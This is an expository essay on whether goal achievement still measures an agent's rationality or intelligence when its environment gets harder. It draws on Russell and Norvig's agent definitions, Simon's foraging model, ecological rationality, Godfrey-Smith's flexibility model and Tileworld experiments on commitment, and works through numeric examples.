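# Intelligence Relative to the Environment: Does Goal Achievement Still Measure Rationality When Environments Get Harder?

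## Rationality as goal achievement, and the objection from harder environments

Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory commonly call an agent rational when it is good at achieving its goals, and many define intelligence in almost the same words. These definitions apply to people, animals, firms and computer programs, and an observer can check them by counting successes, without a theory of what happens inside the agent. But how often an agent succeeds depends partly on its environment, and the same agent will succeed less often in a harder one. Defining rationality as success therefore has the awkward consequence that moving an agent to a harder environment makes it less rational, even if the agent itself has not changed.

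Some writers treat rationality's dependence on the environment as an ordinary fact, and others have proposed measures that try to avoid it. This matters in practice because developers compare AI systems largely by their success rates on tests that differ in difficulty.

### Agent, environment, policy, goal

An agent is a system that receives observations from its surroundings and chooses actions. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. This definition includes people, robots, software and, as a degenerate case, a clock. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including the rule that scores its performance.

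A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. Any policy could in principle be written as a table that lists an action for every possible history of observations, but the table soon becomes absurdly large. Russell and Norvig estimate that an agent that only plays chess would need a table with about 35 to the power of 100 entries.

The goal is whatever the agent is supposed to bring about. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that without a goal, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. When success comes in degrees, a performance measure replaces a simple yes or no. Russell and Norvig want outside observers to set that measure, because an agent that judges its own success can always decide it never wanted what it failed to get.

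A later edition of the textbook chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, combines these elements in a small example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The vacuum cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Its policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. The performance measure awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. Clean squares stay clean, and the agent knows the layout but not where the dirt is. Under these conditions, no other policy has a higher expected score.

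"Harder" also needs a definition, and it is easy to confuse with "more complex". The complexity of an environment is how much there is to it, measured by something such as its size, its rate of change, or the length of its shortest description. Its difficulty is how much success in it requires of an agent. Wooldridge's chapter *Intelligent Agents* borrows Russell and Norvig's list of features that cause difficulty for an agent or its designer. The agent may be unable to observe the full state of its surroundings, its actions may have uncertain effects, and the world may change while it is still deciding. But a task in a complex environment can still be easy. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the complex physical world, yet Russell and Norvig note that its designers can assume constant lighting, familiar parts and two possible actions, accept or reject.

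### Three readings of "rational"

The simplest reading of rationality, the achievement reading, equates it with achieving one's goals. Russell and Norvig say, as a first approximation, that the right action is the one that makes the agent most successful. Definitions of intelligence often take the same form. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70. J. A. Horst's definition equates one kind of intelligence with goal-achieving performance in a complicated environment, and Ben Goertzel's is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments".

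Guan's philosophy thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, expresses this idea in symbols. Let A be an agent, B(A) its actions and E an environment. The agent's performance is P[B(A), E], and the agent is rational in E if P is high enough. Guan notes that this doesn't settle which environment to test in, which aspects of the agent to count, or how high is high enough. The objection from harder environments arises because P depends on E as well as A, so P can fall while A stays the same.

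On the attempt reading, a rational agent acts to achieve its goals, whether or not it succeeds. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of research on software agents, describe rationality "crudely" as the assumption that an agent will act so as to achieve its goals and will not act so as to prevent their achievement, as far as its beliefs permit. The thermostat in Wooldridge's own chapter is a good example. It turns the heating on when the room is cold. If somebody has left the door open, the room may stay cold, but the thermostat has still done what it was there to do. The attempt reading is undemanding, because an agent with absurd beliefs satisfies it by acting on them. Wooldridge and Jennings's wording also gives no way to call one agent more rational than another.

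Russell and Norvig adopt a stricter definition, the expectation reading. For each possible history of observations, an ideally rational agent takes the action with the highest expected performance, given the evidence in that history and its built-in knowledge. Which action is rational therefore depends on the performance measure, the observations so far, the agent's prior knowledge and the actions open to it.

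Russell and Norvig use an example to explain why they define rationality by expected success. A pedestrian sees no traffic on the Champs-Élysées and starts across to greet a friend, but is flattened by a cargo door that fell off an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was still rational, because rationality concerns "expected success given what has been perceived", and the pedestrian could not have perceived the door. Radar for falling doors, or a steel cage to repel them, would have made the pedestrian more successful but no more rational. Russell and Norvig's argument is partly about fairness, but also about design, since an engineer would have to foresee the future to build an agent that always takes whatever action turns out best.

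Even when rationality is judged by expected performance, an agent can be irrational for acting in ignorance it could have avoided. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking has no evidence that a truck is approaching, but the step is still irrational because looking first would have raised expected performance.

### Rationality and intelligence

Wei Dai's forum post *What is the difference between rationality and intelligence?* compares two community definitions. General intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals efficiently in a wide range of domains, and instrumental rationality as the art of choosing actions that steer the future towards outcomes one prefers. These look like the same concept, success at one's goals, so it is unclear why there are two words for it. Dai suspected that the separation was mostly historical, since theorists of rationality started from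 agents with unlimited computing power, while AI researchers started from modest goals and very limited machines.

A reply to the post gives a useful counterexample, a program that plays a solved game such as tic-tac-toe perfectly. The program is perfectly rational but has little intelligence, because it can take in only the state of the board. This suggests that rationality is a relation between an agent's choices and its goals in a given situation, while intelligence is a capacity the agent carries from one situation to the next. That is why Legg and Hutter's definition, distilled from their collection, refers to "a wide range of environments".

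An agent can also succeed without intelligence. Guan's example is a homeowner who grows rich because prices in the neighbourhood happened to rise. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, makes the same point with the marshmallow experiment, in which children who put off eating a sweet receive more sweets later. A child who ends up with more may have foreseen the reward, or may have wanted the sweet at once and made the wrong choice. We cannot tell which from the outcome alone, because it is the same in both cases.

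The distinction affects how worrying the dependence on environment is. A relation changes when either side changes, so a man can become the shortest person in a room without shrinking if taller people walk in. It is stranger for a capacity to rise and fall with the surroundings. But Chen reports that those who define intelligence as adaptation to an environment generally accept that an agent's level of intelligence varies with where it is, much as a history teacher may do well in history and poorly in physics.

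A prominent definition in that family, from the AI researcher Pei Wang, avoids the problem differently. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. In Chen's summary, he holds that adaptation is more about effort than outcome. In a survey of experts that Chen cites, 56% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share among the nine definitions.

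### The objection, step by step

The argument against the achievement reading runs as follows.

1. Take an agent and hold it fixed: its policy, its hardware, its knowledge and its goal.
2. Put it in an environment where it achieves that goal at some rate, say nine times in ten.
3. Make the environment harder, and leave the agent alone.
4. The agent now achieves its goal less often, say one time in ten.
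5. On the achievement reading, an agent is rational to the degree that it achieves its goals. The agent is therefore less rational than it was.
6. Nothing in the agent has changed, so no property of the agent alone can have changed. Either rationality is not a property of the agent alone, or the rate of success does not measure it.

Several authors have come close to this objection, usually without meaning it as a complaint. The nearest informal statement is in a blog post drafted in 2021, *Some thoughts on “rationality”*, which treats the limits on an agent's rationality as relative to its decision problem and environment. On this account, the same agent is rational when it plays tic-tac-toe but only boundedly rational when it makes decisions in an economy, because the economy is far too complex for it to process. The later edition of Russell and Norvig's chapter has a more exact example.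 If the vacuum cleaner loses one point for every move, the policy that was rational without this penalty becomes irrational. Once both squares are clean, the vacuum cleaner keeps moving between them and nets one point a step, while an agent that stayed put would collect two.

*Lifeworld Analysis*, a 1997 paper on how agents fit their surroundings, complicates step 3. It agrees with the objection that one can judge whether behaviour is adaptive only by knowing the agent's environment. But it also holds that agents with different senses and possible actions inhabit different task environments, even when their physical surroundings and goals are identical. A dark wood, for example, is harder for a fox that has lost its hearing. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the agent, and the clean separation in steps 1 and 3 works only if the agent's senses and possible actions stay fixed.

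The argument is valid as it stands against the achievement reading. A defender can reply that the definitions refer to an *ability* to achieve goals, and that an agent keeps its abilities in bad conditions, just as a strong swimmer is still a strong swimmer in a storm. That reply is fair, but it gives up measuring rationality by raw success. It also requires specifying the conditions, since what a swimmer can do depends on the water.

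The objection from harder environments does not apply at all to the attempt reading, because that reading leaves out success and an agent can try as faithfully in a hard environment as in an easy one. But leaving out success also means that the reading does not distinguish a capable agent from a feeble one.

On the expectation reading, a harder environment may or may not make an agent less rational. If the environment becomes harder for every possible policy, the best expected performance also falls, and an agent that was choosing as well as possible may still be doing so. But as the vacuum cleaner example shows, a change in the environment can also leave the best achievable score almost unchanged while lowering a fixed policy's score well below it. The agent then does fall short of rationality, because a better policy was available. The tic-tac-toe remark raises a further difficulty. In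 a complex enough environment, no physical agent can compute the action with the highest expected performance, so every actual agent falls short of the ideal, and the gap widens as the required computation grows.

### A worked example: searching a tree

A simple search problem illustrates the objection. A tree starts from one root and splits in two at every level, so after d levels it has 2^d end points, or leaves. The goal is at one leaf, and every leaf is equally likely to hold it. The agent can check B different leaves before its time runs out, and it gets no hints.

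If the tree has no more than B leaves, the agent can check them all and is certain to find the goal. If it has more, the chance that the goal is among the B leaves checked is B divided by 2^d. The probability of success is therefore min(1, B/2^d). For an agent with B = 1,000:

| Depth of tree | Leaves | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 512 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.98 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 0.49 |
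| 12 | 4,096 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.03 |

Each extra level from depth 10 on halves the agent's chance of achieving its goal. If rationality is goal achievement, an agent that was perfectly rational at depth 9 has lost about 97% of its rationality by depth 15.

Yet the agent makes no mistake. An unsuccessful check rules out one leaf but gives no information about which of the others holds the goal, so every search order that avoids repeats has the same chance of success. No policy limited to 1,000 checks does better at any depth. The agent is therefore ideally rational at every depth on the expectation reading, and at least as blameless on the attempt reading.

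Raw success rates rank agents correctly as long as the tree stays the same. An agent with 2,000 checks finds the goal at depth 12 with probability 0.49, twice the rate of the agent with 1,000. But success rates can rank agents wrongly when the trees differ. If the weaker agent is tested at depth 10 and the stronger one at depth 12, the weaker agent scores 0.98 and the stronger one 0.49.

The tree example also shows that complexity and difficulty are different. If every leaf holds a prize, a tree of depth 15 still has 32,768 leaves, but the search is trivial because any agent that can check a single leaf succeeds.

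### Three possible repairs

One way to fix this measure is to compare the agent's results with the best it could have achieved. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Q*(s, a) is the total expected reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The loss from a single choice is Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a), where a° is the best action and a is the one the agent took. The agent's shortfall in an environment is the sum of its expected losses over a run. A perfectly rational action has zero loss however poor the reward, so hardship that affects every action equally does not count against the agent.

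The measure still depends on the environment. Qian and colleagues compare an agent's losses in training with its losses in deployment, and they attribute part of the gap to changes in the environment between the two. They prove an upper limit on that part, and the limit grows with the statistical distance between the two environments. In tests on two small simulated worlds, they report that such changes did reduce rationality. However, this distance does not measure difficulty, because an easier environment can be just as far from the training environment as a harder one.

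The result then depends on what counts as the best. Qian and colleagues use the true values of actions, even where the agent has no access to them. They acknowledge that an agent can be rational by its own beliefs and objectively wrong, and they choose the objective standard partly because the training of modern systems is mostly a black box. In the tree, the agent with 1,000 checks falls short by 0.97 at depth 15 when compared with a searcher that knows where the goal is, but it matches the best searcher with the same information and number of checks. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality is a standard of the second kind, since it compares a program with the best one its hardware could run.

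Another repair is to average an agent's score over many environments. The score then covers both easy and hard environments, so moving the agent from one to another doesn't change it. The best-known version, Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), sums expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Chen raises a practical objection to averaging. Nobody can list every environment and task, so any feasible test covers only a selection, and the selection introduces a bias.

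The remaining repair is to accept that success falls and report how far the agent gets before it does. In the tree, the agent with 1,000 checks has better than even odds of success down to depth 10, and the agent with 2,000 down to depth 11. These depths rank the agents correctly whichever trees a tester uses, provided the tests go deep enough. José Hernández-Orallo's capability, the area under a curve of success against difficulty, is a measure of this type. It requires a scale of difficulty, which depth provides for the tree. Foraging for food and repairing a computer program come with no such scale, so anyone measuring agents this way has to propose one and defend it.

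## Simon's foraging organism: success as a joint property of agent and surroundings

Unlike the tree in the worked example, an animal's search for food has no single prize and no obvious scale of difficulty such as depth. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who also helped to found artificial intelligence, modelled such an animal in a 1956 paper, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment". He wanted to know how little an organism could get by with. Economists of the time credited decision makers with far more information and computing power than psychologists' theories of learning did. Simon thought that real organisms "satisfice", his word for settling on something good enough, rather than optimise. His "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice", published a year earlier, had approached the problem from the organism's side and promised a sequel about the environment, which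 became the 1956 paper.

### The organism and its maze

In *Models of my life 3*, an extract from his autobiography, Simon recalls building the model around the metaphor of a maze. The organism walks along paths that keep branching. A few of the branching points, scattered at random, hold a heap of food, and each heap makes one meal. If the organism sees food, it goes straight there. If it doesn't, it takes any path and looks again. Its chance of surviving from one meal to the next depends on four numbers:

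- p, the share of branching points that hold food;
- d, the number of paths leading on from each branching point;
- v, the number of moves ahead that the organism can see;
- H, the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

The first two describe the environment and the last two describe the organism.

With each move, d^v new branching points come into view at the edge of the organism's vision. The chance that none of them holds food is (1 − p)^(d^v). The organism can make H moves in all, but it needs v of them to walk to food it has spotted at the edge of its vision, which leaves H − v moves for looking. It starves if it sees nothing on any of those moves, so

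chance of starving = (1 − p)^((H − v)d^v)

and the chance of survival is one minus that. The formula ignores any food already in view at the start, which makes little difference when food is rare.

In a maze with ten paths at every branching point, an organism that sees three moves ahead sees 1,000 new points with each move. If it can make 103 moves between meals, it has 100 moves for looking, so it can inspect 100,000 points before it is too late. If food becomes scarcer, the same organism is less likely to find a meal in time.

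| Share of points with food | Average number of food points among the 100,000 | Chance of surviving to the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | above 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

These are chances for a single meal, and they compound. About 96% of such organisms would survive a thousand meals in a row in the first maze, but only about 1% would survive ten in the second.

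As in the tree search, success falls even though the organism makes no mistakes. The unexplored paths all look alike, so it has no reason to prefer one to another, and it always walks to food that it sees.

### What the formula separates

Suppose a second organism has the same endurance but sees four moves ahead. It can look for food on 99 moves and sees 10,000 new points on each, so it can inspect 990,000 points. One extra move of sight improves its chance of survival almost exactly as much as ten times more food would. It survives with probability above 99.99% where 1 in 100,000 points has food, and about 63% where 1 in 1,000,000 does. An observer who knows only that an organism survives 63% of the time can't tell whether it is the short-sighted one or the long-sighted one in a maze with a tenth as much food.

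The benefit of the extra sight also depends on the maze. At 1 in 10,000, both organisms almost always survive, and their chances of survival differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. At 1 in 1,000,000, they differ by more than 50 points. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a teaching note on a loose computer implementation of the model, also highlights the importance of vision where resources are relatively rare.

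The maze also shows that complexity and difficulty can move in opposite directions. If food stays at 1 in 10,000 places and the original organism still sees three moves ahead, cutting the paths at each branching point from ten to five makes the maze simpler but lowers the chance of survival from above 99.99% to 71%. With two paths, it falls to about 8%. More branches put more places in view at each step, and because food is spread evenly over those places, the extra complexity helps the organism. In the tree with a single prize, extra branches only added places without the prize.

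In Simon's formula, seeing farther takes only a few more moves of looking time. *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* (2022) models a forager whose metabolism also rises with its detection range. The animal wanders at random until food comes within that range, then heads directly for it. The paper treats detection range as the forager's intelligence. In one set of runs, a 0.1 kg animal searched along a line with food 25 or 50 metres apart on average. At very short ranges, adding intelligence shortened the animal's life. The range that gave the longest life, however, depended only weakly on the spacing of the food and on how much detection raised metabolism. So in this model, the best detection range stays roughly the same when food becomes scarcer, even though the animal's prospects change.

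### The ant on the beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) uses an ant walking home across a beach to show how surroundings shape behaviour. The ant angles up a small dune and detours around a pebble. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, and a friend who saw only the drawing might take it for the path of a skier on a rocky slope or of a student searching for a proof in geometry. But the ant has only a general sense of where home lies and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Simon writes that the complexity of the path is "a complexity in the surface of the beach, not a complexity in the ant".

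Simon then proposes that human beings, viewed as behaving systems, are also quite simple, and that most of the apparent complexity of their behaviour reflects their environment. He offers this as an empirical hypothesis and qualifies it in two ways. He restricts it to thinking, leaving out glands and viscera, and he counts a person's store of memories as part of the environment that the person adapts to.

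Simon's ant is good evidence that complicated behaviour need not come from a complicated agent, but it is much weaker evidence about ability. A beetle with no sense of direction might never get home across the same dunes and pebbles, and because the beach is the same for both, it would not explain the difference.

One of Simon's examples shows how much the agent can contribute. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. That leaves 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, and trying them all at a minute each would take a person about three years of full-time work. In the better method Simon describes, the solver works from the right-hand column, assigns one letter at a time, and drops a whole family of assignments as soon as a column fails to add up. This cuts the search to 68 branches, which a person with pencil and paper can search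 in about ten minutes. Because the puzzle is the same in both cases, all of the improvement comes from the policy.

In a 1990 article, "Invariants of Human Behavior", Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task environment as one blade and the computational capabilities of the actor as the other. Neither alone can explain the behaviour. In the foraging model, p and d describe the environment, and v and H describe the organism. *The Sciences of the Artificial* applies the same idea to tools, where fulfilling a purpose depends on the purpose, the tool and the place where the tool has to work. For example, a sundial works better as a clock in Phoenix than in Boston, and it doesn't work at all during the Arctic winter.

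Simon also concluded that because a perfectly adapted agent does exactly what its goals and surroundings require, its behaviour reveals the requirements of the environment but nothing about the agent's own make-up. Only its failures to adapt reveal how it is built. Simon made this complaint about the perfectly rational actor of economics, and the foraging organisms support it. In the rich maze, the short-sighted and long-sighted organisms are practically indistinguishable, and the difference shows only when food is scarce enough for one of them to starve. On this view, the fall in success that makes goal achievement a questionable measure of rationality is also the best available information about the agent.

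### Rules that fit their surroundings

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd built a research programme on the idea that thinking has to fit its surroundings. In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), written with colleagues, they study heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information. They call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of the environment where it is used.

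One such rule applies when a person must choose between two options and has heard of only one. The person picks the familiar option as the larger, richer or more successful of the pair. The rule works well for comparing city populations, because large cities are in the news more. The same person would do badly using it to judge which of two cities is further from home, since people tend to know the places near them. Whether the rule is rational therefore depends on the question.

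Riedl's (2022) master's thesis, *Rationality as Relevance Realization*, contrasts the ecological school, which judges decisions by how well they work in the world, with an axiomatic school that judges them by their consistency with formal rules. *Some thoughts on "rationality"* lists three situations where the ecological approach is most useful because nobody can calculate the best choice. The options and their probabilities may be unknown, the data may be so thin that a sophisticated estimate is further off than a crude rule, or the problem may be well defined but too big to compute.

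Gigerenzer and Todd's claim about rules is plausible, but a person knows many rules and can switch between them when the question changes. An agent that drops the familiarity rule when asked about distances shows an ability that no single rule has. The post sensibly cautions that finding the best rule also takes effort, which may outweigh the gain from using a better one.

### When flexibility pays

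The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used the relation between mind and surroundings to address why there are minds at all. His environmental complexity thesis, set out in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. Complexity here means variety in the states the world can be in. He used a model comparing flexible and fixed behaviour to find out when variety favours thinking.

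A simplified version has two states of the world. A small sea animal lives in water that sometimes contains predators and sometimes doesn't. Growing spines is the right response to predators and a waste otherwise. Let the right response earn one point and the wrong one nothing. A fixed animal always does the same thing, so the better of the two fixed animals earns a point as often as the more common state occurs. A flexible animal follows a cue, such as a chemical in the water, and earns a point as often as the cue is correct. If the cue is right with probability r in either state, and predators are present with probability P, flexibility wins only when

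r > max(P, 1 − P)

With a cue that is right 80% of the time and predators present half the time, the flexible animal averages 0.8 and the fixed one 0.5. If predators are present 90% of the time, the flexible animal still averages 0.8, but an animal that always grows spines averages 0.9. Any resources used to read the cue lower the flexible animal's average. Godfrey-Smith also allows the stakes to differ between the states, so a rare state can matter more than a common one if mistakes in it are deadly.

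Variety alone is therefore not enough to make cognition worthwhile. If no cue predicts when predators will come and go better than chance, an animal gains nothing by trying to adjust to them. In the model, the spiny animal also does worse than the flexible one in changeable water but better in steady water, though neither animal has changed. The ranking of Simon's organisms did not reverse in this way when food became scarcer.

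### From relative success to relative intelligence

These cases firmly establish that an agent's success depends on where it is. Concluding that intelligence itself is relative to an environment requires a second premise, that intelligence is success, and the cases provide no evidence for that premise.

Psychologists and AI researchers differ on the second premise. Riedl notes that psychologists measure rationality by how well people reach their goals in context, but treat intelligence as an approximation of people's maximum processing capability. A psychologist can therefore accept everything in Simon's paper without concluding that intelligence varies with the maze. Riedl also notes that the intelligence AI researchers aim for is much closer to what psychologists call rationality. Their definition of intelligence therefore already includes the premise.

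Two of the models give reason to doubt it even there. Godfrey-Smith's flexible animal detects a difference in its surroundings and responds to it, while its spiny rival does neither. If the spiny animal is more successful in steady water, the natural conclusion is that intelligence was not worth having there. Few people would say that the spiny animal had become the more intelligent one. *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* also reports that extra intelligence shortened a forager's life, which makes sense only if intelligence means something other than staying alive.

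The main reply to the relativist is that intelligence is a disposition, like the ability of the strong swimmer caught in a storm. Simon's model makes this reply more exact. The organism's sight and endurance determine a schedule that gives its chance of survival for every combination of p and d. Moving the organism to a poorer maze changes its chance of survival but not the schedule. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, argues that Simon's own method allows for this. On his account, Simon's models include an inner architecture that stays the same across many environments and helps to explain behaviour in any of them because it constrains how the agent adapts.

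The reply needs a boundary between the agent and its environment, and Simon's choice of boundary creates a problem for it. If memory belongs to the environment, so does the trick for solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, and a person who learns the trick has moved to an easier environment without becoming more capable. Most people would say the person had become better at such puzzles. Simon had a good reason for his choice, since he was looking for the few fixed limits on human thought, but a measure of what an agent can do has to count what the agent knows. The objection from harder environments already treats knowledge as part of the agent, because it holds the agent's knowledge fixed.

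It can also be hard to give dispositions a single ranking that holds across environments. Suppose one organism sees three moves ahead and has 100 moves for looking, while another sees four moves ahead but has only 20. In a maze with ten paths at every branching point, the first can inspect 100,000 points before it starves and the second 200,000, so the second is the better forager. With three paths, the first can inspect 2,700 points and the second 1,620, so the first is better. Making food rarer could not reverse the order in this way, because in a maze with a given number of paths, the organism that can inspect more points has the better chance at every density of food. Scarcity only lowers both organisms' chances.

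A narrower version of the relativist's claim is sound. Moving to a barren maze does not make an agent a worse forager, but the question of which of these two organisms is the better forager in general has no answer until someone decides which mazes to count and how much weight to give each.

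## Tileworld: software agents in a world that changes faster and faster

Tileworld is a simulated world for testing software agents that have to think while their surroundings change. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and steering around obstacles. Each hole has a score, which the agent earns by filling it. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses. Unlike in Simon's maze, deciding where to go takes time, and a hole can vanish while the agent is heading for it.

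Pollack and Ringuette, in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), used Tileworld to study strategies for deciding when to reason and when to act. They expected the right strategy to depend largely on the environment, so they built a deliberately artificial world whose features they could vary one at a time. Tileworld is useful for examining the objection from harder environments because a researcher can run exactly the same program in a slow world and a fast one.

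### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the game so that the agent only has to reach a hole before it vanishes. Planning a route takes a set number of time steps, while the world keeps changing. Another setting, the rate of world change, determines how fast the world's clock runs compared with the agent's. Doubling it halves the number of moves an agent can make during a hole's lifetime.

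They measured an agent's effectiveness as a ratio:

effectiveness = total value of the holes the agent filled / total value of all the holes that appeared

A bold agent carries out its whole plan before planning again, while a cautious agent makes a new plan after every step. In the standard experiment, Kinny and Georgeff set how long planning took, ran each agent in worlds that changed at different rates, and plotted effectiveness against the rate of change. Both kinds of agent became less effective as the world changed faster.

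When planning was slow, the bold agent did better than the cautious one. Suppose a hole is ten moves away and a plan takes four time steps. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 steps. The cautious agent plans before each of its ten moves and arrives after 50, by which time the hole may be gone. If a plan takes only one step, they arrive after 11 and 20 steps, so caution is much less of a handicap. Caution also helps when the world changes quickly, because a bold agent may spend a long time walking towards a hole that no longer exists. When planning was fast, the cautious agent caught up with the bold one at high rates of change.

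A modified bold agent beat both the original bold agent and the cautious one. It stuck to its plan unless its target vanished, in which case it replanned at once. It avoided most of the planning the cautious agent did, and it didn't keep travelling to targets that had vanished, as the original bold agent did.

The rate of world change is the ratio between the world's clock and the agent's, so it describes the agent as much as the world. An agent that moves and plans at half speed in the original world is in the same position as the original agent in a world running twice as fast. As with survival rates in Simon's maze, an observer who sees only the agent's effectiveness can't tell these cases apart.

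### A larger test of commitment

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack later repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. Agents now needed fuel, had several kinds of goal, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, which gave them more to reason about. The experiment ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, 7,854 in all. Commitment ranged from an agent that seldom reconsidered its options before finishing a plan to one that stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

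The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. Its lead varied, though, and at the slowest and fastest rates the difference could easily have been due to chance. The table gives Pollack's t statistic, the gap between the two agents' average scores relative to its statistical uncertainty, for five of the 11 rates.

| Rate of change | t | Chance probability below |
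|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 4.13 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 7.00 | 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | 0.0005 |
| 60 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

In the slowest world, scores varied widely because in some runs an agent could complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at almost everything, so their scores could not differ much. A tester who used only the fastest setting would find no good evidence that commitment matters, although it matters a great deal at a third of that speed.

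Pollack attributes the rise and fall of the advantage to two losses that grow with the rate of change: the time an agent spends reconsidering and the good opportunities it misses. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to think about them, so it saves little by ignoring them. As the world speeds up, ignoring them saves more, but missing a good opportunity also does more harm, because an agent that can complete only a few tasks needs to succeed at each one it takes on.

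### Holes that no agent could have filled

Part of the fall in effectiveness comes from the ratio itself. Suppose every hole is worth the same and an agent always needs ten steps to reach and fill one. In a game of 1,000 steps, it fills 100 holes. If 100 holes appear at suitable moments, its effectiveness is 1. If 200 appear, it is at most 0.5, and if 1,000 appear, at most 0.1. An agent that fills 100 holes in all three games does as well as possible at ten steps per hole, but its effectiveness falls by 90% from the first game to the third.

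The rest of the fall comes from the agent's own losses. An agent that walks to a vanished hole, or plans for so long that its target expires, misses points that a better policy might have earned. The published ratio mixes these losses with holes that were out of reach from the start. Dividing the agent's score by that of the best feasible program, as Russell's bounded optimality would suggest, would separate the two.

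Finding that score is difficult even in a toy world. Lloyd-Kelly, Gobet and Lane report in *A Question of Balance* (2015) that for a single agent in a Tileworld with only holes, calculating the best policy becomes intractable on a grid of just 16 or 25 squares. Their own grid has 1,225 squares, holds tiles as well as holes, and contains two to eight competing agents.

The experiments by Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues also show how much an agent's measured success depends on the choice of denominator. They divide Tileworld's complexity into an intrinsic part, which is how often tiles and holes appear and how soon they vanish, and an extrinsic part, which is the number of agents. At high intrinsic complexity, tiles and holes are more plentiful than at moderate complexity but last half as long. The researchers report raw scores, with one point for each hole filled, and do not divide them by the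 number of holes.

One of their agents works out every move from scratch and never changes how it chooses. With two such agents on the grid, the average score rose from 381.5 at moderate intrinsic complexity to 427.5 at high, an increase of 12%. Each game lasted 28,800 seconds, and a new hole appeared each second with probability 0.5 at the moderate setting and 0.9 at the high one, so about 14,400 and 25,920 holes should have appeared, respectively. The share that each agent filled fell from 2.6% to 1.6%. These agents therefore did better in the more complex world by raw score but worse by Kinny and Georgeff's ratio.

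More predictably, this agent's average score at high intrinsic complexity fell when competitors were added, to 387.5 with four agents on the grid and 375.6 with eight. Supplying more to collect and adding rivals for it both count as added complexity, but the first mostly raised scores and the second mostly lowered them.

*Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* (2004) criticises Tileworld and similar test worlds for lacking a general way to measure how complex and changeable they are. An experimenter can add agents or make holes disappear sooner, but has no common unit for comparing the two changes.

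### When the order of agents changes

A better denominator would not solve the problem, because changing the environment can reduce some agents' effectiveness more than others' and so change which agent is ahead. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), compared bold and cautious agents on a grid of 20 by 20 squares at rates of change from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above it.

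The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is slightly surprising, since the cautious agent's extra planning carried no penalty. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the intuition that it is better to stick with a plan while the world is unlikely to change much. Rescaling the scores in each world cannot remove the reversal, because dividing both agents' scores by the same positive number does not change their order. The bold agent still leads in the slow world and the cautious agent in the fast one.

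Averaging produces a single ranking but, as with Simon's foragers, the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a bold agent scores 0.8 in a slow world and 0.2 in a fast one, while a cautious agent scores 0.6 and 0.3. With equal weights, the bold agent scores higher, averaging 0.5 to the cautious agent's 0.45. If the fast world has more than two thirds of the weight, the cautious agent comes out ahead.

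The reversal is weaker evidence about agents in general than it first appears, because the bold and cautious agents had fixed habits, and an agent could instead switch between the two. Schut and Wooldridge built an agent that did so. To estimate whether reconsidering was worthwhile, it divided the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of new holes it expected to have appeared since it last deliberated. It made this estimate before each move and reconsidered if its chosen hole was at least that far away. If the average distance is ten steps, the agent reconsiders at ten or more steps from its target when it expects one new hole, and at two or more when it expects five.

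When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both rivals at every rate of change. It reconsidered more often as the world changed faster, without being reprogrammed. But Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent information about how quickly holes tended to appear, and left having it learn this for itself to future work.

When a plan took four time steps, the adaptive agent and the bold agent were about equally effective, though the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. Effectiveness measures only the holes an agent fills, so the bold agent's extra moves did not count against it. If moves used up fuel, the adaptive agent would be clearly better.

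Some reversals come from limits on computation, and changing an agent's habits would not remove them. Simari and Parsons, in *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, compared two ways of designing a Tileworld agent. One calculates the best action for every possible state of the world. The other commits to a goal, plans how to reach it and reconsiders from time to time. The calculating agent did consistently better in small worlds because it considered every possibility. It did not do consistently better in large worlds, where finding an exact solution this way required too much computation.

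### Memory and planning under change

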